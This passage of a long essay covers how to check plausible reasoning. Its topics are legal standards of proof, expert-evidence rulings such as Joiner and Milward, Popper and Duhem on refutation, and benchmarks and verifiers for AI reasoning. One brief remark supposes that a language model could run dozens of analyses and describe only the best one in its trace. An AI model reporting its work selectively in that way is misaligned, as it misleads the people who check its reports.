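The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that courts decide such questions by comparing explanations, a view they call relative plausibility. Pardo and Allen (2007) argue that inference to the best explanation accounts for both the overall structure of proof at trial and the value of individual pieces of evidence. In a civil case, the plaintiff wins if her account explains the evidence better than the defendant's. In a criminal case, the fact-finder (the jury, or a judge sitting without one) should convict only if there is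 a plausible account in which the defendant is guilty and none in which she is innocent. The town's story is better than Dana's because it explains what the jogger saw. But a jogger can easily misjudge the length of a driver's hair, so Dana's story is still plausible and a criminal court should acquit her.

The obvious objection is that the better account may still come from a bad lot. If Dana tells a silly lie, the town's account may be the better of two poor ones. In *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, Ho (2019) questions whether legal proof is comparative in the way the theory requires. Allen and Pardo can answer that fact-finders may construct their own accounts, including one in which Dana lied for some other reason. The criminal standard also requires more than a better story, since any plausible account of innocence is enough to acquit.

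Deciding how plausible a story must be is harder. *Decision Theory and Relative Plausibility* describes the lack of a criterion as a recurrent criticism and proposes one from decision theory. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, accepts Allen and Pardo's description of fact-finding but thinks it is consistent with probability theory, which they reject as an account of proof. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, points out that neither relative plausibility nor probabilism has an objective way to measure the strength of evidence. That seems right, because a fact-finder who cannot say how plausible Dana's story is will not find it easier to estimate its probability.

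### Proof as a probability

Legal probabilism treats the standard of proof as a threshold that the probability of a claim must exceed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes it as a minority view among legal scholars. Its advantage is that the threshold can be derived by weighing the harm of accepting a false claim against the harm of rejecting a true one.

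Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *a* the loss from accepting it if it is false, and *b* the loss from rejecting it if it is true.

- Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a.
- Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × b.

Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × a is less than p × b. Adding p × a to both sides gives a < p × (a + b), so the court should accept the claim when:

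p > a ÷ (a + b)

| Cost of wrongly accepting ÷ cost of wrongly rejecting | Threshold | Legal standard it might represent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Preponderance of the evidence (most civil cases) |
| 3 to 4 | 0.75 to 0.8 | Clear and convincing evidence (for example, committing someone to a hospital) |
| 9 | 0.9 | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| 19 | 0.95 | Beyond a reasonable doubt, on a stricter reading |

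The formula leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, which fuller versions include. It also doesn't fix the ratio of false convictions to false acquittals. If a hundred defendants each had a 92% probability of guilt, a court with a 90% threshold would convict them all. That would produce about eight false convictions and no false acquittals, which is far from a ratio of one to nine.

The same formula applies to deciding whether to accept a step in a reasoning trace. When appendicitis was on the list, the woman with the fever had a 60% probability of a kidney infection. That might be enough to start antibiotics, if giving them unnecessarily does little harm, but it is far too low to send her home without a scan. A checker's threshold must therefore depend on what somebody will do with the conclusion.

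The best objection to legal probabilism is that a probability sometimes seems insufficient, however high it is. Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody knows which prisoner took no part. The probability that any given prisoner is guilty is 0.99, which is above every threshold in the table, yet few people would convict him on that basis. Comparing accounts may handle this case better, because the story that this prisoner stood aside also fits everything known about him in particular.

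Some probabilists reply that a court should lower the probability when the evidence is suspiciously thin. This works for a plaintiff whose only evidence against a bus company is that it owns 80% of the buses in town, since she might have looked for more. It doesn't help with the prisoners, because there is nothing more to find. Others accept the uncomfortable result and call the intuition against it a bias, pointing out that people trust eyewitnesses who are often wrong. Some American appeal courts have upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on a DNA match from a database search, which is largely statistical evidence. These rulings make the second reply more credible, though a DNA match does connect the defendant with the scene.

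Physicians use statistics about groups more readily than courts do. If a disease is common among similar patients, that is a good reason to suspect it, and a checker of medical reasoning should accept it as one. In a legal trace, a checker should flag a step that infers what one person did only from what most of their group did.

Calculating probabilities also reveals errors in reasoning that sounds convincing. Suppose an expert testifies that a defendant's blood matches blood from the crime scene, and that 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. Suppose also that the defendant had a 1% chance of being the source before the test. Among 10,000 people in his position, 100 would be the source and would match, and 495 of the other 9,900 would match by coincidence. The probability that the blood is his is therefore 100 ÷ 595, or about 17%. Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy"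 for the mistake of concluding from the 5% figure that the blood is 95% likely to be his.

An English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after hearing a flawed statistical argument. A paediatrician testified that one cot death in a family like hers had a probability of 1 in 8,543, and squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent, and these may not have been, because brothers share genes and a home. The figure also means little unless it is compared with the probability that a mother murders two babies, which is also tiny. An appeal court later reversed the conviction.

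Norman Fenton and Martin Neil have since modelled the case as a network of linked probabilities. In their model, the evidence at trial, such as bruising and no signs of disease, raised the probability of guilt from about 8% to 70%, which is too low for a conviction. New evidence that one son had been ill then lowered it to under 0.5%. These figures depend on the starting estimates, but the model makes those estimates explicit so that a critic can change them.

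### How jurors build stories

Allen and Pardo present relative plausibility as a description of what courts do. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had already studied how jurors reason. In their story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened, learn what the possible verdicts are, and choose the verdict that best fits the story.

In a 1986 study, Pennington and Hastie showed people a film of a murder trial and asked them to talk through their decisions. Participants who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same testimony. About 55% of the events they mentioned came from the testimony, and they inferred the rest, such as what the defendant intended. By the standard of the first section, nearly half the events in their stories were ungrounded unless an inference supported them.

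In an experiment published in 1988, students heard the same evidence in different orders. They heard each side's evidence either in the order of the events or witness by witness, which breaks up the story. The table shows how many students chose a verdict of guilty of murder.

| | Defence evidence in story order | Defence evidence by witness |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution evidence in story order | 59% | 78% |
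| Prosecution evidence by witness | 31% | 63% |

When only one side's evidence was in story order, verdicts favored that side much more often. This is good evidence that people judge by stories, but it also shows a weakness in judging that way, because the order of the evidence has nothing to do with guilt. A reader who grades a model's trace as a whole could make the same mistake, since models easily write coherent stories. One precaution is to give the checker the same evidence in a different order and see whether the verdict changes.

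The experiments support relative plausibility less than they may seem to. In *Thin empirics*, Simon (2019) tends to agree that the theory is the best account of proof, but objects that Allen and Pardo offer no data or testable hypotheses, and denies that the story model can make up for this. Hastie's own 2019 paper is titled *The case for relative plausibility theory: Promising, but insufficient*. Story-building doesn't establish that jurors compare the parties' accounts, because a juror can build one story without seriously considering another.

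### The analytical gap

Judges check some inferences before a jury hears them. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), US federal judges have had to decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to admit. In two later cases, experts argued that a chemical had caused a worker's cancer, and the courts examined their reasoning much as a step-level checker would.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he repaired. He had also smoked. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours, but those mice had received massive doses by injection and had a different type of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people, and the Supreme Court found a problem with each:

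| People studied | Problem |
|---|---|
| Former workers at an Italian electrical plant | There were more lung cancer deaths than expected, but the researchers did not link them to the plant. |
| Workers at an American chemical plant | The increase in lung cancer deaths was not statistically significant. |
| Workers at a Norwegian cable factory | They had been exposed to mineral oil, and the study did not mention PCBs. |
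| People exposed to PCBs in Japan | They had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens, including toxic rice oil that they ate. |

The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". It did not require the data to entail the opinion. An expert may infer effects in people from animal studies, for example, but has to explain why the inference is reasonable in that case. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in part, objected that the trial judge had assessed the studies one at a time, although the experts had relied on them together. He did not think it unscientific for experienced professionals to weigh all the available evidence.

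The federal appeals court in Boston, the First Circuit, adopted a similar view in *Milward v. Acuity* (2011). Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician who had worked with products containing benzene, developed a rare leukaemia called APL. His expert, a toxicologist, combined several lines of evidence:

- Benzene causes the wider family of leukaemias to which APL belongs.
- The members of that family probably originate in the same kind of cell.
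- Benzene damages chromosomes and inhibits an enzyme, and some drugs that inhibit the same enzyme cause APL.
- The studies of exposed workers pointed in the same direction, but APL is so rare that they included too few cases for statistical significance.

The trial judge found each line of evidence inadequate and excluded the testimony. The First Circuit reversed because an inference from the combined evidence can be reliable even if no single line would support it. The appeals court described the expert's method as inference to the best explanation. The expert had to consider a range of plausible explanations, rank them, look for evidence that would distinguish them, and use professional judgement to reach a conclusion.

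Milward still lost his case. He also had to show that benzene had caused his own leukaemia, and most cases of APL have no known cause. His medical expert could not adequately rule out an unknown cause in his case, and in 2016 the First Circuit upheld the exclusion of her testimony. An unknown cause is the "none of the above" hypothesis from the discussion of bad lots, and here it probably had a high prior.

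### One study at a time, or all together

A court can go wrong whether it reviews studies one at a time or together. Suppose the odds that a chemical causes a disease are 1 to 10 before anyone looks at the evidence, and five studies each have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a causal link. One study raises the odds only to 2 to 10, a probability of 17%, so a judge who considered each study alone would reject all five. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, which raises them to 32 to 10, a probability of 76%. If the studies are not independent, multiplying their ratios can overstate the evidence.

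That result assumes the five studies are independent. If all five research teams made the same mistake, such as failing to ask who smoked, the fifth study adds almost nothing to the first and the probability stays near 17%. A judge told only that the five studies agreed could easily miss this.

Reviewing studies one at a time can identify a study that tested the wrong chemical or ignored another cause, but it misses the combined support that several weak studies can provide. Reviewing them together reveals that support and any conflicts between studies, but a worthless study or a shared flaw can go unnoticed if the expert simply appeals to professional judgement. It works best to review the studies individually first, then together. On the Court's description, the Norwegian study in *Joiner* provided no evidence about PCBs, so it should have been excluded before the evidence was weighed.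 The small studies in *Milward* had some bearing on the question, so they should have been included. Someone checking a model's trace can likewise first test whether each cited fact is grounded and relevant, then assess how strongly the remaining facts together support the conclusion.

### What judges now require of experts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Before the rule was amended in December 2023, many courts treated doubts about these requirements as something for the jury to weigh, not as grounds for exclusion. Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives this as one reason for the amendment. The party offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony "more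 likely than not" meets the requirements.

The judge decides whether the expert's opinion is more likely than not the result of reliable reasoning, a threshold of 0.5, and leaves the jury to decide whether the opinion is true. A checker can also assess whether reasoning is reliable separately from whether its conclusion is true.

Appeal courts have since applied the amended rule to particular steps in experts' reasoning. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), a patent case, an expert had testified that three companies agreed to pay a certain royalty per unit. The full Federal Circuit read the licences, found that they did not support this, and ordered a new trial on damages. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of testimony from a physician who had blamed a weedkiller for a man's blood cancer without reliably ruling out obesity, a rival explanation. The court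 added that there is no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony.

The amendment still allows the reasoning in *Milward*, because a judge can find that an expert has weighed a body of evidence reliably. But it makes it harder to rely on the decision's more permissive passages, which treat weak factual support as a matter for the jury.

### Evidence from machines

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it may not apply when a party offers the system's output without an expert. In 2025 the committee that drafts the rules of evidence proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to the output. The committee's example was an AI report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

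Public comments on the proposed rule were mixed. A lawyers' association feared that it would cover surveillance footage and location data that courts already admit routinely. Other critics thought it too narrow because it would apply only to evidence that a party acknowledges came from AI. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it.

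The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. The drafters recognised that sometimes nobody can explain how a system reached a result, and that the court should then usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party could overcome this with an expert's account of how the system was trained and studies showing a low rate of error. The note to the draft adds that the tests in those studies should resemble the case at hand. This condition is sensible for language models too, since a model that does well on exam questions may do worse with a disorderly case file.

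Furman also points out that a lawyer cannot cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer could ask a chatbot follow-up questions, but this would be a poor substitute because its answers might not accurately describe how it produced the original output.

Proposed Rule 707 now seems unlikely to become law soon. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that panellists at an October committee meeting had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the judiciary's AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimates that even if the committee revives the rule, it could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026.

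Some lawyers are examining how expert witnesses use AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas lawsuit over a fatal explosion in which an engineer serving as 3M's expert witness produced about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history midway through his deposition, without a court order. He had asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault", and the jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault. In a Connecticut case, a magistrate judge ordered an expert to disclose her prompts because they were part of her method, but the order is on hold until another judge reviews it.

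The engineer's request fixed the conclusion before the search for reasons began. Every sentence in such a report could be grounded and reasonable, so checking the sentences alone would not reveal that nobody had looked for the best explanation. The equivalent precaution for a model's reasoning trace is to give the checker the prompt as well as the steps.

### Checking legal reasoning written by a model

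Researchers have checked the individual steps of legal reasoning much less than those of mathematical reasoning. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, examined models' answers to college-level multiple-choice questions about civil procedure. They developed a classification of errors through manual analysis, then used a language model to look for those errors in the reasoning. Adding the classification to the models' instructions improved their performance only marginally.

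*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain. Its system identifies the points in dispute, reasons about them step by step, and uses a trained verifier to judge whether each step is correct, makes progress and could lead to the right outcome. When the verifier finds an error, the system tries to correct it. The researchers trained the system on data from 58,130 Hong Kong court cases. With Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, agreement with the courts' decisions rose from 72.37% to 80.27%. This is encouraging, but a model can predict the right winner for a bad legal reason. The system also combined training, checking and correction, so the total gain does not show how much the checking contributed.

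In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher represent legal reasoning as a graph of arguments. They demonstrate this on a single case, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, in which the Supreme Court considered whether a disabled woman could sue a hotel over its website when she never intended to stay there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned four briefs, 164 pages in all, into a graph of 40 arguments, with 52 links for attacks between arguments and 40 for support. A graph suits defeasible reasoning better than a proof does, because a reader can see which objections must be answered for a conclusion to hold.

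The model also wrote a program to check the graph. The program confirms that every link connects two existing arguments, but it cannot check whether one argument actually attacks the other. It is also supposed to confirm that the links follow the order in which the briefs were filed, but that part of the published code never compares dates, so it would report success for any graph with at least one attack. The code also lists the disability groups' brief before Laufer's, although the groups filed theirs a week later.

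A structural check would miss a possible error in the model's first answer in the dialogue, which relied on "the Fourth Circuit's analysis" although the case had come from the First Circuit. The Fourth Circuit had ruled the same way in another of Laufer's lawsuits, so the reference may be a slip or a legitimate citation, and someone would have to read the decisions to find out. Claude's output included the caveat that "legal accuracy requires expert validation". But an expert could not settle the matter by looking up the result, because the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot in December 2023 without deciding whether Laufer could sue.

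## How scientists test hypotheses

A court has to decide on the evidence that the parties bring, but a scientist can often collect more. Scientists can therefore come up with a hypothesis in any way and test it by its predictions, without first judging how good a guess it was. They deduce what an observation or experiment should show if the hypothesis is true, then check whether it does.

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gave the best-known account of this division of work. He held that having a new idea neither needs logical analysis nor allows it, and he left the matter to psychologists. Logic comes in once somebody has put the idea forward. Philosophers call the procedure the hypothetico-deductive method:

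1. Propose a hypothesis.
2. Deduce a prediction from it, with the help of other statements that scientists already accept.
3. Make the observation or run the experiment.
4. If the prediction fails, reject or revise the hypothesis. If it succeeds, keep the hypothesis for now and test another prediction.

If a hypothesis implies a prediction and the prediction is false, the hypothesis must be false. But inferring that the hypothesis is true because the prediction is true is invalid. This error is called affirming the consequent, and it is the fallacy in Peirce's schema. For example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of observed white swans proves it. Popper concluded that scientists can refute general theories but never verify them.

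The reverse is true of claims that something exists, which observation can prove but not refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that one sighting would prove that there are unicorns, but no failed search could prove that there are none. Similarly, "There is an unseen planet near the Sun" can't be refuted until somebody specifies where the planet should be.

Popper also denied that passing tests makes a theory even probable. This is harder to accept, because by Bayes' rule a successful prediction raises the probability of a hypothesis whenever the prediction was more likely to succeed if the hypothesis was true than if it was false. Popper thought that justifying any such probability would require a principle of induction, which would itself require another principle, and so on without end. The worry is fair, but a physician who must choose a treatment today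 still has to rely on the hypothesis that has passed its tests.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Refutation has a difficulty of its own. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis hardly ever yields a prediction by itself. Scientists also need auxiliary assumptions, about their instruments, the surroundings and other theories. The full argument is therefore:

> If the hypothesis and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the prediction is true.
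> The prediction is false.
> So the hypothesis or at least one auxiliary assumption is false.

This inference is valid, but it does not show which premise is false. If the laboratory finds no bacteria in the urine of the woman with the fever, she may not have a kidney infection, or she may have taken antibiotics before she came.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts Duhem's example of an experiment on light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it would travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault's experiment indicated the reverse, and many physicists thought this refuted the theory. Duhem replied that the error might lie in some other assumption, such as how water acts on the particles. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all beliefs. Somebody who expects brick houses on Elm Street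 and sees none can keep her belief about Elm Street by concluding that she is on the wrong street. Quine thought a person could keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of her other beliefs.

Popper admitted that logic allows such rescues, but he proposed a rule of method that scientists should not save a theory by inventing an assumption for that purpose alone. The history of astronomy shows that it is hard to tell when this rule applies.

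### Neptune, Vulcan and Planet X

Astronomers explained the orbit of Uranus by giving up the auxiliary assumption that there were only seven planets. Johann Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, the day he received Le Verrier's letter, according to Astronomy's *March 11, 1811* (2026). The philosopher Donald Gillies notes that the planet was 52 arcminutes, or just under one degree, from its predicted position.

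Le Verrier inferred that Vulcan existed in 1859 by the same reasoning, because the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun was moving round slightly faster than it should have under Newton's theory. He died in 1877 still convinced of this, according to MacTutor, an archive on the history of mathematics. Others kept searching, and one astronomer photographed the sky near the Sun during the eclipse of 1901, as *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013) describes. The faulty assumption this time was Newton's theory.

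*The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) describes a third case. Early in the twentieth century, Percival Lowell inferred a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses from small irregularities remaining in the orbit of Uranus. In 1930, Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto roughly where Planet X should have been. But Pluto has only about 1/3,200 of the mass Lowell's calculation required. The irregularities were not real, and disappeared when astronomers revised Neptune's mass by 0.5%.

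| Irregular orbit | Planet inferred | Assumption that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uranus, 1846 | Neptune | The list of planets was complete |
| Mercury, 1859 | Vulcan | Newton's theory was exactly right |
| Uranus, early 1900s | Planet X | Astronomers had the right mass for Neptune |

All three inferences have the same form. A planet departs from its predicted orbit, an unseen planet would explain the departure, and so an unseen planet probably exists. Someone who checked only this reasoning could not have accepted the inference to Neptune and rejected the one to Vulcan. If anything, the case for Vulcan was stronger, because the method had already worked once.

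Probabilities do not distinguish the two cases either. Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's theory a 95% chance of being right and, independently, the list of planets a 60% chance of being complete. Suppose also that the irregularity is impossible if both are right and equally likely in every other case. Before the irregularity was observed, the chance that both were right was 57% (0.95 × 0.6). The observation rules that out, leaving possibilities that had a combined chance of 43%, of which 38 points belong to the case where Newton is right and the list is incomplete. The probability that Newton's theory is right therefore falls only to 88%, while the probability that the list is complete falls to 7%. This partly answers Duhem, since an astronomer can have good grounds for blaming one assumption even though logic alone cannot show which is false. But with the same starting probabilities,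 the astronomer would also blame the list of planets for Mercury's irregularity, which was actually due to an error in Newton's theory.

Only further observation distinguished the cases, and even those observations had to be interpreted carefully. Pluto's discovery near its predicted position was a coincidence. Neptune orbits at 30 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, rather than the 36 Le Verrier calculated, and has about half the mass he estimated. His success supported his claim that there was a planet in that part of the sky, but not all his other claims about it.

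The Vulcan hypothesis can still be defended. *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass?* (2025) proposes that astronomers missed Vulcan because it is a tiny black hole. The paper calculates that Vulcan's effects on Venus, Earth and Mars would differ from those of general relativity by at least a factor of two, yet it concludes that the hypothesis is not definitively ruled out. It is useful to ask whether such a defense leads to a new prediction that somebody can soon test. Le Verrier's explanation of the irregularities in Uranus's orbit predicted a new planet, and Galle found Neptune on the first night he searched for it.

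### Checks on the procedure

Because the step alone reveals little, scientists have developed standards for how to run the test. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) urged researchers to follow the same steps on every problem: devise alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. For the woman with the fever, a scan is such an experiment, because an infected kidney and an inflamed appendix look different. Taking her temperature again would exclude neither disease, since both cause fever.

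Duhem had argued that no experiment could conclusively decide between two theories. Platt's standard is consistent with this, since he asked only that each outcome exclude a hypothesis "as nearly as possible". An experiment also cannot exclude a rival hypothesis that nobody has considered.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives a more general standard. Data support a hypothesis only if two conditions hold:

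- The hypothesis agrees with the data.
- If the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well.

The second temperature reading was consistent with a kidney infection, but it probably would have been even if the patient had appendicitis, so it was not a severe test of the kidney-infection hypothesis.

Mayo uses this standard to criticise tests that rely only on likelihood ratios. Suppose somebody sees one white swan and compares two hypotheses, "90% of swans are white" and "all swans are black". A white swan is impossible under the second, so the ratio in favour of the first is infinite. Yet one white swan does almost nothing to rule out that 30% of swans are white. The ratio is correct for those two hypotheses, but it is a mistake to treat it as strong evidence that 90% of swans are white.

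She also objects that the likelihood ratio does not account for how the researcher searched. Suppose a team tests 20 useless drugs, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the team publishes only that result, it looks the same as a result from a team that tested a single drug. Mayo holds that the search weakens the evidence. Many Bayesians reply that the result means the same however the team found it. They can still allow for the search by counting all 20 results as evidence, or by giving a low prior to a hypothesis picked from many. But readers can do this only if they know about the other 19 drugs, so both sides need a record of the search.

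Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data. In a 2024 talk, Mayo called preregistration a welcome reform in statistics, along with attempts to replicate results. Le Verrier did something similar when he published Neptune's predicted position in June 1846, three months before Galle looked for the planet. Adams's prediction appeared only after the planet's location was known, which is one reason it is less impressive.

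A language model can run dozens of analyses in an hour and describe only the best one in its trace, so a checker needs the log of everything the model ran. Similarly, a court may need the prompts an expert witness used.

### Calculations with a checkable answer

Some scientific work by models is easy to check because it ends in a number. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that the models of early 2025 could not solve most of its research-level problems. Models have improved quickly since then. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and tools for running code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

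The model had at first seemed to do worse, because Chandra and colleagues marked several more of its answers wrong. The experts who had contributed those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and once they had corrected these, the model's answer was right every time. Experts usually recheck a solution only when the model disagrees with it, so a wrong answer could survive if both reached it. That is unlikely when nobody could guess the number, but some of the experts had used AI tools themselves, so the two calculations were not always independent.

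A correct number does not guarantee a sound derivation, as *PHYRD* (2026) points out for theoretical physics and as the violin mute example showed earlier. Wrong answers can also come from steps that look well grounded. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found a relevant paper and copied its five-dimensional formulas into a four-dimensional problem. A checker who confirmed only that the formulas were in the paper would have accepted the step.

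GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which every other model also missed. It gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, which required reasoning from effect to cause. This is closer to abduction than the other problems are, but a single question is weak evidence, especially since its solution involved some wordplay on the prompt's terms.

### Research without an answer key

Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in her work, after building a theory, asking a good question about it and making the question precise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more of that process. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. Researchers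 who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, fixed their own technical problems and run hundreds of experiments. They had also started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. It tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no signal of such a change could be found inside the model. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example".

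When a test on a small dataset finds nothing, the hypothesis may be false, or the dataset may have been too small to reveal the effect. This ambiguity is an example of the Duhem-Quine problem. Suppose a test finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none and 30% of the time when there is one. A negative result is then 95% likely if there is no effect and 70% likely if there is one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 against the hypothesis. If the test detected 90% of real effects, the ratio would be 9.5. Before accepting a step such as "we tested this and it failed", a checker should ask how likely the test was to succeed if the hypothesis was true.

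Checking the agents' steps for honesty would not have helped much, because Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. AI reviewers identified many of the serious flaws, including the leap that Nguyen criticised, but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The agents' own review program never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

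Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is better evidence about what to check than about what current models can do.

### Automating the attempt to refute

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that designs and runs its own tests. Despite its name, it tries to refute the null hypothesis, which is that the supposed effect does not exist, rather than the hypothesis of interest. In one example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune-system protein, and the null hypothesis is that it does not.

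A language model first proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is. A second check, also by a language model, discards proposals that the null hypothesis does not really imply. The system then writes and runs code to test the proposal on existing data. The result is a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if the proposal is true. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value:

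e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

The published example is consistent with κ = 0.5, which makes e equal to 1 ÷ (2√p). POPPER multiplies the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the user will tolerate. With α = 0.1, the product must reach 10.

The rule works because, if the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier tests showed, so their product also averages at most 1. Since the product is never negative, it then cannot reach 10 more than a tenth of the time, because those cases alone would push its average above 1. The guarantee holds even if the system stops as soon as the product is large enough. With ordinary p-values, testing until a result is significant would produce far too many false positives.

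| Test of ZAP70 | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its activity correlates with that of pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Variants that affect its activity also affect the pathway | None obtained | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Rare variants are associated with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

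The e-values come from the formula, and the 0.5 in the third row is the value that gives the published total. The total exceeds 10, so POPPER rejects the null hypothesis.

The second test is doubtful, though. Immune cells use both ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway, so tissues with more immune cells would show a correlation even if the gene regulated nothing. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the null hypothesis implies no correlation, which it doesn't here. Without that test, the total would be about 5.8 and POPPER would not have rejected the null hypothesis.

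With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and α = 0.1, Huang and colleagues measured these rates on one general set of hypotheses and two sets about genes:

| | General set | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| True hypotheses confirmed (power) | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

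The false-positive rate stays close to the promised 10% only if a language model reliably discards irrelevant tests. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate on the interleukin-2 set was 78%. The researchers also measured false positives on data whose columns they had shuffled at random. Shuffling destroys misleading correlations along with real effects, so these figures do not measure how often POPPER would wrongly accept a correlation like the one above as evidence of regulation. Misreading a p-value was the most common cause of the failures analyzed (35.9%).

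Even if POPPER's 10% error rate is reliable, more than 10% of the hypotheses it confirms could be false. If a model generates 100 hypotheses and 10 are true, POPPER would confirm 6 of the true ones at about 60% power and 9 of the 90 false ones at a 10% error rate. Only 6 of the 15 confirmed hypotheses would be true, and the other 4 true ones would be among the 85 it did not confirm.

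## Grading plausible steps with rubrics and trained verifiers

POPPER can test a claim about a gene because databases hold relevant measurements. Most steps in a diagnosis or a legal argument cannot be tested by experiment or proved, so a person or a model has to judge how well the evidence supports them. A person can use a written rubric, and a model can be trained on many such judgements.

### Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency

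In 1977 Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who worked in informal logic (the study of arguments in ordinary language), proposed three criteria for a good argument to replace strict validity:

- Relevance: whether a premise is true makes a difference to whether the conclusion is true. "Birds have wings" is relevant to whether birds can fly. "The Earth has oxygen" is barely relevant, although birds need to breathe.
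- Acceptability: a premise deserves acceptance, either because it is true or because the arguer and the audience both accept it in that context.
- Sufficiency: the premises together give enough grounds to make it reasonable to believe the conclusion.

Blair later called sufficiency a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation. Like standards of proof, sufficiency depends on the decision being made, so grounds sufficient for ordering a urine test may not be sufficient for sending a patient home.

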